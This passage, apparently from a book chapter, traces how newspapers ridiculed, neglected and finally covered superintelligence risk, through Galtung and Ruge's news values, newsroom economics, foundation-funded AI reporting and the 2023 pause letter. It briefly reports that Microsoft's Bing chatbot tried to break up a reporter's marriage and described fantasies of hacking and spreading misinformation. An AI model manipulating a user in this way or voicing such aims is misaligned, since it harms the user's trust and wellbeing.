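The comparison with religion was more damaging because it was about the people who believed in the idea, not just the imagery. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional society for electrical engineers, devoted an issue to the singularity. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the issue's introduction, promised readers the idea "in all its loopy glory". The title refers to the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world. Even so, the editors had looked for contributors who hadn't already taken a side, and all but a few of those they found met that standard.

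The science journalist John Horgan reported in *The consciousness conundrum* (2008) that brain specialists found talk of merging minds with machines naive. A post titled *The Singularity* on Andrew Sullivan's political blog quotes Horgan's conclusion that this was "a religious rather than a scientific vision", along with the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds". *Newsweek* published Horgan's article *Ray Kurzweil's vision of a 'Singularity'* (2009) under the heading "Science Cult".

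Horgan's fullest attack came in 2010, after *The New York Times* ran a long feature on Kurzweil in its Sunday business section. In *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American, he complained that the *Times* wanted readers to take the singularity seriously because accomplished people believed in it. He wrote that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. He also suspected Kurzweil's motives, because Kurzweil sold books, films and health supplements, and had helped set up a "Singularity University" that charged up to $25,000 for a course.

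Horgan's scientific objection was to Kurzweil's argument that the brain is far simpler than it looks. Kurzweil reasoned that the brain's design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, a manageable amount of information. Horgan replied that geneticists and neuroscientists kept finding deeper levels of complexity. Ten years after scientists decoded the human genome, the work had led to little useful medicine, and Alzheimer's drugs kept failing. He was right to object. The instructions may fit in 50 million bytes, but short instructions can be very hard to understand, especially when a growing embryo has to carry them out. Scientists have not reverse-engineered the brain, which Kurzweil expected them to do by the mid-2020s.

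But this is an argument against only one route to AGI, the one that depends on understanding the brain. Good's argument doesn't require that understanding, and the language models behind ChatGPT learned from text without a working map of the brain. Horgan had good evidence that Kurzweil was wrong about biology, and he used it to tell readers not to take Kurzweil seriously about anything. He also dismissed the one sceptic quoted by the *Times*, a physicist who thought innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, as equally "kooky".

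### Cegłowski's people in robes

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a more careful version of the religious comparison in an October 2016 talk in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He asked the audience to imagine people in funny robes at the door, announcing that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone taking the "inside view" examines their arguments, which seem irrefutable after an hour, while someone taking the "outside view" notices that they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Cegłowski thought clever people usually give the outside view too little weight, given that clever people can argue others into almost anything. He knew he was persuadable himself, as a radio show about conspiracies had sometimes convinced him on the drive home that a UFO was about to abduct him.

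He thought belief in superintelligence looked bad from the outside. The believers expected an all-powerful being that would be either benevolent or a devil, they insisted people must act now, and they needed money. He counted four ways in which superintelligence was supposed to make people immortal. He also distrusted their habit of multiplying enormous numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities until no other problem seemed worth working on.

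Cegłowski also offered eleven arguments against the claim itself, several of them humorous. One was that being much more intelligent doesn't guarantee control, because Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a cat carrier. Another was that intelligence need not bring ambition, because the smartest person Cegłowski had ever met was a roommate who mostly played *World of Warcraft*. More seriously, he argued that successful AI came from feeding huge amounts of data to fairly simple networks, which had no part that a machine could keep adjusting to make itself smarter. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered him point by point.

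Cegłowski's talk opens with the best reply to the outside view. In 1945 someone asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. The question was as apocalyptic as anything in Bostrom's book, and the physicists at Los Alamos used the inside view to answer it, calculating whether the reaction could sustain itself. Cegłowski argued that they understood nuclear reactions well, whereas people now understand minds about as well as alchemists understood chemistry. That is as good a reason to doubt anyone who is sure machines won't destroy us as it is to doubt anyone who is sure they will.

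### How much absurdity proves

Yudkowsky called the underlying habit the "absurdity heuristic". Scott Alexander quotes his account of when it fails in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, an Astral Codex Ten post about how to avoid dismissing ideas like evolution as absurd without further thought. Yudkowsky argues that the heuristic fails when people rely on surface impressions although they could know the underlying laws. A rising helium balloon seems absurd to someone who has only seen objects fall, but not to someone who can calculate its buoyancy. The heuristic also fails when people ignore studies because the results seem wrong, or assume the world fifty years from now will look like this one. In 1913, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for saying, among other things, that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic.

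Yudkowsky went too far when he added that calling predictions absurd had done worse over the past few centuries than saying "I don't know". De Forest is remembered because he was right, and nobody keeps a list of the absurd-sounding predictions that failed. It is fairer to conclude that a claim's strangeness counts against it until someone examines the argument, and much less after that. Cegłowski was right that apocalyptic movements have a terrible record, but that record is an average and can't be used to identify the rare warning that is correct.

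How soon to investigate a warning depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Price compares this to an emergency room, where doctors investigate many harmless chest pains to avoid missing one heart attack. His argument seems sufficient for a newspaper, which only had to decide whether to spend a week of a reporter's time. Cegłowski would object that this is the same trick with enormous numbers, and it would be if the conclusion were that everyone should give up other work and study AI. An editor could still reasonably publish nothing after a week of reporting, but it is harder to defend publishing a joke without doing the reporting.

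### Always ten years away

Failed forecasts are better grounds for doubt than a resemblance to science fiction or religion, because they are evidence about how reliable the forecasters are. AI had many of them, from the Navy's hopes for the Perceptron onward. It had also gone through two "AI winters", periods when funding collapsed after promised results failed to appear. The first came in the 1970s. In Britain it followed a damning 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, after which the government cut support for most university AI research. The second followed the failure of the expert-systems business in the late 1980s, and AI's share of *New York Times* coverage fell over the same years.

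J. Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, described the history of AI as "littered with" researchers whose breakthroughs later disappointed. He borrowed an image from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who accused AI researchers of a "first step fallacy". A monkey that climbs a tree gets slightly nearer the moon, but it can't reach the moon by climbing. This is a useful warning against treating every better chess program as progress towards AGI. But it doesn't help identify which techniques are dead ends, and neural networks had looked like one for decades.

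Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, generalized from the record of failed forecasts after speaking at the 2011 Singularity Summit. In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, he predicted that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be". He distrusted any prophet who expected the biggest event in history within the prophet's own lifetime. That is a fair reason to discount Kurzweil, who hoped to live forever and needed the date to be soon, but any event that happens at all happens in somebody's lifetime. Shermer also thought AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence. He had no better support for that figure than Kurzweil had for 2045, and his forecast has aged worse than many of those he mocked.

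AI researchers' forecasting record was also less embarrassing than people remembered. Most of the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 gave far more cautious forecasts than the one *Life* attributed to Minsky. Reporters later distrusted AI researchers partly because of bold forecasts that earlier reporters had chosen to print.

### Alexander's nine dangers

In 2014, Scott Alexander mocked the news coverage that resulted from Bostrom's book, published that year. His Slate Star Codex post *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk* consists of nine imaginary news items about dangers other than AI.

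| Danger | What the imaginary reporter does | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists seizing a failed state | Opens with action films and thrillers | They meet the danger as fiction |
| Runaway global warming | Quotes scientists who point out that carbon dioxide isn't that high yet | A fact about today seems to answer a claim about the future |
| Nuclear war | Adds that bombed factories would mean lost jobs | The end of civilisation appears beside unemployment |
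| A worldwide depression | Compares it to a late pay cheque | A nuisance sets the scale |
| Climate change | Explains it well, under a picture from a disaster film | They remember the picture |
| An asteroid strike | Moves on to landslides and suggests stabilising cliffs | They get a solution to a different problem |
| A hurricane | Credits the warning to "meteorology nerds" | They learn what the experts are like, but not why they are worried |
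| A Russian invasion of Ukraine | Shows that one battalion can't parachute at night, so there will be no invasion | A flaw in one example looks like a flaw in the whole claim |
| An incurable plague | Calls it fascinating for people who like microbiology | The danger becomes a hobby |

None of these reporters denies the danger, and several of the facts they add are true. Most of the techniques appeared in real coverage. The climate article with the film picture could be the BBC's 2012 report, and *The Register* had called the Cambridge scientists "boffins". In 2015 newspapers did something close to the asteroid item when they attached Hawking's warning about superintelligence to a letter about autonomous weapons. Cegłowski did something like the Ukraine item in 2016, when he told his audience that anyone who worries about AI must also believe in nanotechnology and immortality, although Good's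 argument depends on neither.

A weakness of the parody is that its readers already believe in nuclear war and hurricanes. If the nerds were warning about Sandberg's demons, the same sentence would read like fair reporting. The joke works only for people who already accept that AI is a real danger, as hurricanes are, which was the question in dispute. Some of the techniques are also defensible, because readers can act on news about jobs and "not yet" is relevant to a claim about timing.

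Alexander conceded in a note at the top that the press had done "a much better job than I expected" and deserved some credit. Because he had good reason to complain, his concession suggests that specialists in 2014 were expecting worse ridicule than they got.

His readers argued about it in the comments. The first didn't really blame reporters, who would have found that most academics working on "AI" meant ordinary software and rarely discussed extinction. Another cited a 1985 paper in which the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff estimated that a general theory of problem solving was most likely 2 to 25 years away, and asked whether anyone was still optimistic. A third pointed out that neither the United Nations nor the American government seemed to take the idea seriously. All three were using the outside view, and their facts were roughly right in 2014.

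### Ridicule and the amount of coverage

Ridicule does not seem to have kept superintelligence out of the news, since the versions people laughed at most tended to get more coverage. Kurzweil's plan to live forever drew the most mockery and got the cover of *Time* in 2011, while the Singularity Institute's work on machine goals got little mockery or coverage. Agar and Vilaça make a related point in their title, *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025). A danger that resembles a famous film may get more attention than a duller one.

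The jokes continued after coverage took off. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* recalls that *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June 2023, around the time another headline warned that evil robots could "Rise Up Like the Terminator". In 2025 the journalist Will Douglas Heaven compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. Ridicule did not prevent initial or sustained coverage.

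Ridicule may have delayed serious coverage. Lev Grossman of *Time* admitted to an "intellectual gag reflex", and other journalists presumably reacted the same way. Ridicule could also have affected coverage indirectly, through the scientists whom reporters phoned. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed work on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares the suspicion to what people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Price told a news agency in 2012 that he wanted to push the subject forward "in the respectable scientific community", so he evidently thought it was not yet established there.

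A reporter who calls scientists about a subject will conclude that nobody respectable is worried, whether the scientists stay silent for fear of looking foolish or have thought about the subject and find it implausible. Telling the two apart would require accounts from researchers who kept quiet or editors who turned stories down, and editors rarely keep a record of the stories they didn't run.

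## How newsrooms choose, staff and pay for stories

Editors also turn down stories they believe, because a newspaper has room for only a fraction of the day's events. On almost any day before 2022, there was no new event involving superintelligence to report. An editor who accepted every step of Good's argument could still have doubted that readers needed to hear about it that week.

### Two stories from September 2005

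Galtung and Ruge's *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965) is one of the most influential accounts of how an event becomes news. It examines how Norwegian newspapers covered crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and compares the press to a listener scanning a crowded radio dial, who stops at signals that are strong, clear and familiar. Galtung and Ruge drew eight criteria from this comparison and added four more that they thought mattered at least in the north-western part of the world.

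In September 2005 Apple launched the iPod nano, a small music player. The table compares the scores for that launch with those for an article a reporter might have proposed that month, about whether machines could keep designing better machines until they far surpassed people.

| Criterion | Product launch | Superintelligence article | Stronger story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency: it unfolds between two issues of the paper | Over in a morning | Takes decades and has no date | Launch |
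| Size | A new music player | Possibly the end of human control | Superintelligence |
| Clarity | A smaller iPod is on sale | Specialists disagree about what would happen | Launch |
| Familiarity and relevance | Readers can buy one | Nothing in readers' lives resembles it | Launch |
| Fit with expectations | Readers expect new gadgets | Readers expect it in films | Launch |
| Surprise | Apple often launches music players | Few readers have heard the argument | Superintelligence |
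| Continuity: it is already in the news | iPods are | Hardly mentioned since Bill Joy's essay | Launch |
| Balance with the rest of the page | Could lighten a page of war news | Could do the same | Neither |
| Powerful countries | United States | Mostly the United States and Britain | Neither |
| Powerful or famous people | Steve Jobs | Researchers few readers know | Launch |
| A person who makes it happen | Jobs presents it on stage | Nobody has built the machine | Launch |
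| Bad news | No | Yes | Superintelligence |

The launch scores higher on seven criteria and superintelligence on three, with two ties. Someone else might score a few rows differently, for example by counting Kurzweil as famous, and the list doesn't include weights for the criteria. Galtung and Ruge also had no observations of journalists at work, and described their first eight factors as common-sense psychology.

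Frequency, meaning how well an event's timespan fits the publication schedule, probably matters most here. A murder happens between two issues of a daily paper, so the paper can tell the whole story the next morning. Slow changes go unreported until they reach a climax. Galtung and Ruge give the example of a dam whose construction goes unnoticed until its inauguration. In 2005, superintelligence was only something a few specialists thought somebody might build, so newspapers had no comparable event to report.

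Galtung and Ruge thought newspapers prefer bad news partly because bad things happen fast. An aeroplane takes a long time to build but only moments to crash, so a crash fits a daily paper much better than the building does. Warnings of an AI disaster lacked this advantage because the disaster hadn't happened.

They also noticed that a story about a person needs only one interview, while a story about how a society works needs many interviews and a lot of data. This may be why two of the most prominent magazine articles on the subject centred on Kurzweil and Bostrom.

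In *What is news?* (2016), Harcup and O'Neill revised the criteria after examining ten British newspapers from a week in November 2014 and the stories people shared most online that year. Their fifteen criteria include celebrity, conflict, arresting pictures and "shareability", and a story generally has to meet at least one. The launch still fits the criteria well, but superintelligence now qualifies easily too, as bad news, as a surprise and because it could affect so many people. The revised list therefore can't explain why so few articles appeared. Harcup and O'Neill studied stories that newspapers had published, not those editors had rejected, and they acknowledge that what runs also depends on luck, deadlines and money.

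Money may explain more than the criteria do. Harcup and O'Neill cite the media scholar Sigurd Allern, who proposed that newsrooms also apply commercial tests. On this view, they are less likely to run stories that are costly to report and more likely to run those that arrive partly prepared, with a press release and a photo opportunity. A product launch comes with both, whereas checking Good's argument would have taken days of phone calls.

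### Waiting for something to happen

A news peg, a dated event that gives an editor a reason to run a story now, can get a slow-moving subject into the news. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, show how this worked for genetically modified crops, another technical subject with uncertain long-term dangers. They collected 767 articles that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published between 1978 and 2004.

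Some argue that science and business reporters find it hard to cover research steadily because it has no clear end. One discovery leads to the next, and the important application may be decades away. These reporters therefore rely on routine occasions for a story, such as a new study, an official report, a press conference or a product. Ethical questions are even harder to tie to an event, so editors tend to leave them to the opinion pages. The 2014 warning by Hawking, Russell and their co-authors fits this pattern, since *The Independent* ran it as commentary.

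In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen set out to create a news peg. Campaigners had complained since the early 1980s that regulators were monitoring modified crops badly, with little success. Bohlen suspected that StarLink, a type of corn approved only for animal feed, had got into human food, and sent some taco shells to a laboratory. When the laboratory found StarLink in them, he searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be receptive. *The Washington Post* ran the story, Kraft recalled the shells, and coverage of plant biotechnology rose to its highest level in the whole period. The campaigners' complaint had not changed, but reporters now had a specific event, company and product to write about. People worried about superintelligence had no product they could test in this way.

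StarLink had a good news peg but still had to compete with other stories. The two newspapers published 155 articles on plant biotechnology in 2000, compared with 774 on Elián González, a Cuban boy at the centre of a custody dispute. The disputed presidential election then drew attention away from any political fallout over StarLink. Nisbet and Huge cite the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, who argued that the press has a limited "carrying capacity", so one rising issue usually pushes out another. Joy's essay in *Wired* also appeared in 2000. Nanotechnology, one of his three dangers, got 33 articles in the two newspapers that year, compared with 24 on alien abductions, UFOs and Roswell.

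The economist Anthony Downs had already described how such bursts of interest begin and end. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, which the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length, divided public attention to a problem into five stages:

1. Some experts are alarmed, but the public isn't paying attention.
2. A dramatic event, or something else, causes sudden public alarm, along with confidence that someone can solve the problem.
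3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost.
4. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals.

Much of this fits superintelligence. Joy's essay caused alarm, then lost most of its news value within about a month. Downs also observed that parts of an old issue may become attached to a newer one, as superintelligence became attached to autonomous weapons in 2015.

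Downs's model fits worse in other ways. He thought a problem was usually at its worst before the public noticed it, as with racism, poverty and malnutrition, but superintelligence was not harming anyone in 1995. Interest in Joy's essay also faded for lack of a second story, rather than because readers had realised how much a solution would cost. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organisational activity on an issue peaks during public concern or just after it, but the Singularity Institute opened more than twenty years before sustained coverage began.

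Nisbet and Huge note that researchers have criticised Downs for not explaining what drives the cycle. This is a serious gap for superintelligence, because the delay in coverage is a very long first stage in his model, and Downs says only that the stages vary in length.

### Frightening stories had readers

Fear ought to have shortened that first stage, because the frightening articles about AI that newspapers published in 2023 apparently drew many readers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of this coverage, collected three examples in Freethink.

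| Article | Claim about its readers | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth's "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", *Financial Times* | Most-read story on the website on the day it appeared | Hogarth |
| "AI worst case scenarios", *The Guardian* | Five times as many readers as "AI best case scenarios" | Steve Rose of *The Guardian*, in a tweet he later deleted |
| Kevin Roose's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, *The New York Times* | "One of the most-read stories in New York Times history" | Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer |

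None of these claims includes a number of readers, and only one compares a frightening article with a hopeful one. Roose's article is also weak evidence of interest in superintelligence. It described a chatbot that tried to break up his marriage, which people might read for many reasons. Hogarth's article is the best example because it was about AGI and what might follow. It was among the *Financial Times*'s most-read articles of the year, according to *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a post by an employee of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains and pays reporters.

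Weiss-Blatt asked journalists why the reaction to AI was so extreme. Matthew Hutson of *The New Yorker* said that people naturally pay more attention to threats, and that AI differs from social media because it might act on its own. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, wasn't surprised that negative scenarios got more clicks. He added that a large part of the purpose of news is to hold people to account, which congratulating a company doesn't do. Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica said everyone had grown up watching AI take over the world in films. Karen Hao, then at *The Wall Street Journal*, thought people feared later harms because they could already see smaller ones.

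Most of these explanations can't account for the timing. People were also drawn to threats in 1995, when *The Terminator* had been out for eleven years. Hao's answer fits the timing better, since ordinary readers could see few harms from AI before the 2010s.

*Time* already had evidence of reader demand at the end of 2011, when it counted its cover story about the singularity among the articles that readers had emailed, retweeted and written in about most. Even so, sustained coverage did not begin for more than a decade.

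One likely reason is that a general warning is news only once. Harcup and O'Neill reprint a list of the ten British news stories that people shared most on Facebook in 2014, the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In two of them, the *Express* forecast an arctic winter and the *Mirror* warned that giant spiders would invade British homes "this autumn". Both stories tied the threat to a season, and an editor could run something similar the next year. A newspaper that had explained Bostrom's argument had little to add a week later, because as far as readers could tell superintelligence was no closer. That changed when companies began releasing new chatbots every few months.

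Editors also had no way to measure interest in articles they hadn't published. Harcup and O'Neill cite a study that found clicks affected what the five largest Dutch newspapers chose to cover. Choosing stories this way helps a subject that already appears regularly much more than one that appears once a year.

### Gadgets, business and missing staff

Once a story has a peg, an editor assigns it to a desk, and that choice affects how much coverage follows. In Nisbet and Huge's sample, science writers contributed the largest share of news coverage in the early years and business reporters did later. Political and general reporters never wrote more than about 12% of the articles in any period. By contrast, they wrote a quarter of the coverage of stem-cell research in 2001, when it became a political fight and the two newspapers published nearly 500 articles on it. Newspapers have more political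 reporters than science writers and give politics more space, so coverage of a subject can grow quickly once politicians argue about it, which they rarely did about superintelligence before 2023.

Computing was at first even less prominent in general news. According to Tow Center's *From Backend Systems to Back Pockets*, trade publications such as *ComputerWorld* provided most technology coverage until *Wired* became one of the first mainstream magazines to focus on consumers. When general outlets began covering technology, they mostly treated it as light news. James Ball, in Columbia Journalism Review's *We need a new model for tech journalism* (2018), describes the technology news of the 1990s as upbeat stories about founders in garages. Later, television newscasts spent their last five minutes on people queuing for a phone.

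Technology reporters depended on companies for products and interviews. Tow Center's *Technology Coverage Versus Technology Criticism* lists embargoes, which are agreements not to publish before a set time, and exclusive access among the constraints on their work. No company was selling a superintelligence, so reporters got neither embargoed news nor exclusive access on that subject. AI suited the business pages, but an argument about 2050 is of little use to an investor deciding whether to buy shares this year.

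Science desks might have been better suited to the subject, but some newsrooms were cutting them. CNN dismissed its whole science and technology team in December 2008. Timothy B. Lee, a reporter with a master's degree in computer science, described "wave after wave of layoffs" in journalism in a 2024 essay republished by Nieman Lab. He wrote that this had been true for his whole 17-year career, apart from a brief period of investor enthusiasm between 2013 and 2015. But superintelligence was just as rare in the news during the 1980s, when newspapers had far more money.

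*The Case for Journalism on AI* contains the only published estimate of how many reporters cover AI. It quotes Shakeel Hashim, who also worked at the Tarbell Center, as estimating in early 2025 that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time, not counting the center's own fellows. The post doesn't explain how he arrived at these numbers, and a low figure would help the center, which raises money to train more reporters. But even if the true number was ten times as high, reporters with other beats must have written many of the AI headlines in Factiva from one Monday that August.

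### What pays and what doesn't

Lee's essay is mainly about why articles on technology are shallow, and much of his explanation concerns the incentives of reporters and their employers. A reporter pitching "the next big thing" has a reason to exaggerate it. Once she starts work, she has a reason not to ask too many sceptical questions, because she may have to drop the story and have nothing to show for her time if the technology turns out to be unimportant. *Forbes* and *Fortune* both put the founders of Theranos and FTX on their covers before those companies collapsed.

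A general newspaper has little financial reason to hire reporters with technical expertise. People who understand computer science can earn more as engineers, and most readers won't notice if an article gets the details right. A well-informed reporter might also cost the paper money by rejecting sensational stories that would have drawn traffic. At *Ars Technica*, by contrast, Lee had readers who worked with computers and pointed out his slightest error within minutes. He also needed fewer words to explain the basics there than at *Vox*, where he had to win over people who knew very little about technology before they lost interest. An article on superintelligence for a general newspaper has to introduce several unfamiliar ideas before it reaches the news.

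Lee uses self-driving cars as an example of what readers want. In December 2023 Waymo, Google's sister company, reported that its cars had driven more than seven million miles without a human driver and had 75% fewer crashes involving injuries than people driving on the same roads. Lee and another reporter agreed that hardly anyone would read about it, and Lee's article did get little attention. A single crash involving a self-driving car gets wide coverage, even when the car isn't at fault.

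These factors explain bad articles better than they explain a lack of articles. If exaggerated stories are cheap to produce and popular, newspapers should have been full of shallow predictions about superintelligence in the 1990s. But the template Lee describes requires a start-up with a product and a founder to photograph, and the Singularity Institute had no product, so reporters had little to exaggerate.

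### Other complaints about technology companies

By the time AI companies with famous founders existed, many reporters were looking for a different kind of story. Coverage of Facebook and Google became much more critical after the American election of 2016. Ball thought this came late, writing in 2018 that the largest technology companies had built their businesses for 25 years or more before facing serious scrutiny, although they now affected violent extremism, political polarisation and fair employment. Lee's explanation for the change is that Google and Facebook were no longer start-ups that needed introducing, so reporters began to treat them like oil and drug companies, which mostly make the news when they do something wrong.

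Stories about biased software, surveillance and the power of platforms were easier to report than stories about superintelligence. A reporter can interview people rejected by a discriminatory hiring program, the company that made it has to answer questions, and a regulator may investigate. A reporter writing about a machine that doesn't exist has no victims to interview or documents to cite. Journalists also have a principled reason to prefer the present. In Straight Arrow's 2026 article *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* said that a "healthy press" should concentrate on what is possible now.

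It is harder to show that these stories took space from coverage of superintelligence. Vicsek and colleagues found that just before ChatGPT, newspapers wrote far more about AI's shortcomings than about threats to human existence, so one kind of criticism could have displaced the other. But total coverage of AI had grown enormously since 2014, so editors weren't dividing a fixed number of pages, and reporters may have found the evidence for present harms stronger. Reporters probably lacked time more than space. Ball describes technology reporters who had to cover harassment, the dark web, Facebook's business model and whatever was going viral that week, and thought even the best seemed stretched thin.

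Those reporters also had personal reasons to doubt what technology companies told them. Lee writes that Google and Facebook absorbed much of the advertising money that used to go to publishers. Max Read, a journalist interviewed in Columbia Journalism Review's *Max Read on What ‘AGI Is Coming’ Actually Means* (2025), thinks journalism was also left worse off when venture capitalists invested heavily in online media, and again when publishers reorganised around video to suit Facebook. By 2024, as Engadget reported, *The New York Times*, The Intercept and several other publishers were suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

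When Read wrote an article for *New York* magazine, he asked its publisher, Vox Media, to leave it out of a licence that let OpenAI use the company's articles. He says lawyers told him they couldn't exclude it or tell him what OpenAI would use it for. He signed because he needed the money. By his rough calculation, the article was worth between $5 and $50 to OpenAI.

A journalist with this history will tend to hear "AGI is coming" as a sales pitch. Read thinks the term has no agreed meaning and that reporters who repeat it help OpenAI raise money. Investors do pay for such expectations, but a company can profit from a prediction that is also true, and people with nothing to sell had been predicting AGI since the 1960s.

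Distrust can't have caused much of the delay, because publishers had little reason to resent AI researchers before OpenAI was founded in 2015. Read himself denied that journalists were underestimating AI. He pointed out that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest newspapers were believers, and he blamed *The New York Times* for much of the latest excitement.

### Reporters paid by foundations

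Charitable foundations can pay for careful reporting on a subject when advertisers and readers won't, and they support the reporters of *Vox*'s Future Perfect section. Lee recommends this arrangement because the reporters belong fully to an ordinary newsroom but are protected from its commercial pressures. According to *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a Future Perfect investigation exposed questionable non-disclosure agreements at OpenAI, which the company promptly changed.

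The Tarbell Center places reporters in many newsrooms at once. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes three months of training followed by nine months at a news organisation, and past hosts include CBS News, *Time* and *MIT Technology Review*. In 2025 the fellowship paid $50,000. In October 2026 the center announced that it would give away at least $10 million more by the end of 2027. The money could pay for entire reporting teams, according to Roush (2026) in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reported that the first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast on the American public broadcaster NPR presented by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose.

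Most of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's funders already believed that advanced AI could be very dangerous. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, calls the center "close to the AI safety movement". Manifund's grants database page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists about $26 million in donations since 2022. Coefficient Giving, the successor to Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of this, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Cambridge centre on existential risk, gave 8%.

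Critics see a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accused AI-sceptical donors of paying to "insert reporters in major newsrooms" who then amplify the donors' concerns. In 2025 OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about an article by a reporter whom Tarbell had paid. According to Roush (2025), *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*, the company objected because the article mentioned the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI and was also one of Tarbell's donors.

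In Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tarbell replied that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write. It added that attempts to discredit its journalists showed why their funding mattered.

OpenAI chose a weak example, since the Future of Life Institute had given $150,000, less than 1% of the total. The objection is stronger against Coefficient Giving, which provides most of the money and also funds AI safety research. A firewall can stop a donor from changing an article, but the donor has already influenced the news by paying for a reporter to cover AI instead of, say, housing. The people who choose the fellows may also share the donors' outlook without anyone telling them what to think. *The Case for Journalism on AI* listed outlets that treat AGI as "mere marketing hype" among the problems with current coverage. When a reader objected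 that scepticism is a legitimate position, the author agreed the post had gone too far.

Other funders favour different stories. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that pays for reporting, gives journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate surveillance, government algorithms and the construction of data centres. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the Center complains that technology companies are capturing the media through grants and promoting "extinction narratives". Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, reports that OpenAI, for example, doubled its support for a programme at the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, half in cash and half in credits for its own products. That programme began by paying local newspapers to use AI, not to report on it, but a newspaper that depends on OpenAI's money has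 an obvious reason to avoid criticising the company.

Most of this money arrived too late to affect the delay. Tarbell's first recorded donation was in 2022, and OpenAI made its first grants to Lenfest in 2024. Of these programmes, only Future Perfect was publishing several years before ChatGPT, and it began more than half a century after Good's paper.

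## How the subject became regular news, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced a million users five days later. Readers could now question a chatbot themselves instead of relying on a reporter's account of what it could do. That June, they had seen only the LaMDA transcripts that Blake Lemoine chose to publish, and had to decide whether to trust him.

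After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, editors finally had events that suited a daily paper, such as Google rushing out a rival and New York City's schools blocking ChatGPT on their computers. Few of the stories were about AGI. But OpenAI's charter stated its aim of building AGI, so business reporters who profiled the company had a reason to explain the term.

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, spent two hours talking to the chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine, Bing. People mostly remember his column for the chatbot's attempt to break up his marriage, but the chatbot also described fantasies about hacking computers and spreading misinformation. Roose wrote that he knew such programs only predict the next word, but he worried that they might persuade people to do destructive things and might eventually be able to do them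 on their own. This was still a guess about the future, and hacking by AI did not become news for another three years.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later, Microsoft researchers who had tested it published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". At the end of the month, the Future of Life Institute publicised an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The *Financial Times*, which Nerlich quotes, counted more than a thousand eminent signatories from universities, politics and technology companies, including Musk, Russell and Bengio.

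The letters of 2015 and 2017 had been about weapons, and reporters had added superintelligence as background. This time the signatories asked directly whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". No laboratory paused, and reporters were used to covering open letters. The important change was in who signed. Canadian reporters had quoted Bengio for years about the promise of AI, and he was now asking for it to stop.

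Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. On March 29 *Time* published his essay "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted a worldwide ban on large training runs, and thought governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. He had been warning that such an AI would probably kill everyone for about twenty years, mostly on mailing lists and blogs, and the pause letter gave *Time* a reason to publish the warning that week.

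The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted the essay at the White House press briefing and asked whether it sounded good that everyone on Earth would die. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, laughed and complimented him on his delivery before giving a routine answer about policy. The essay obviously still drew ridicule, but a reporter had now publicly asked the American government about it.

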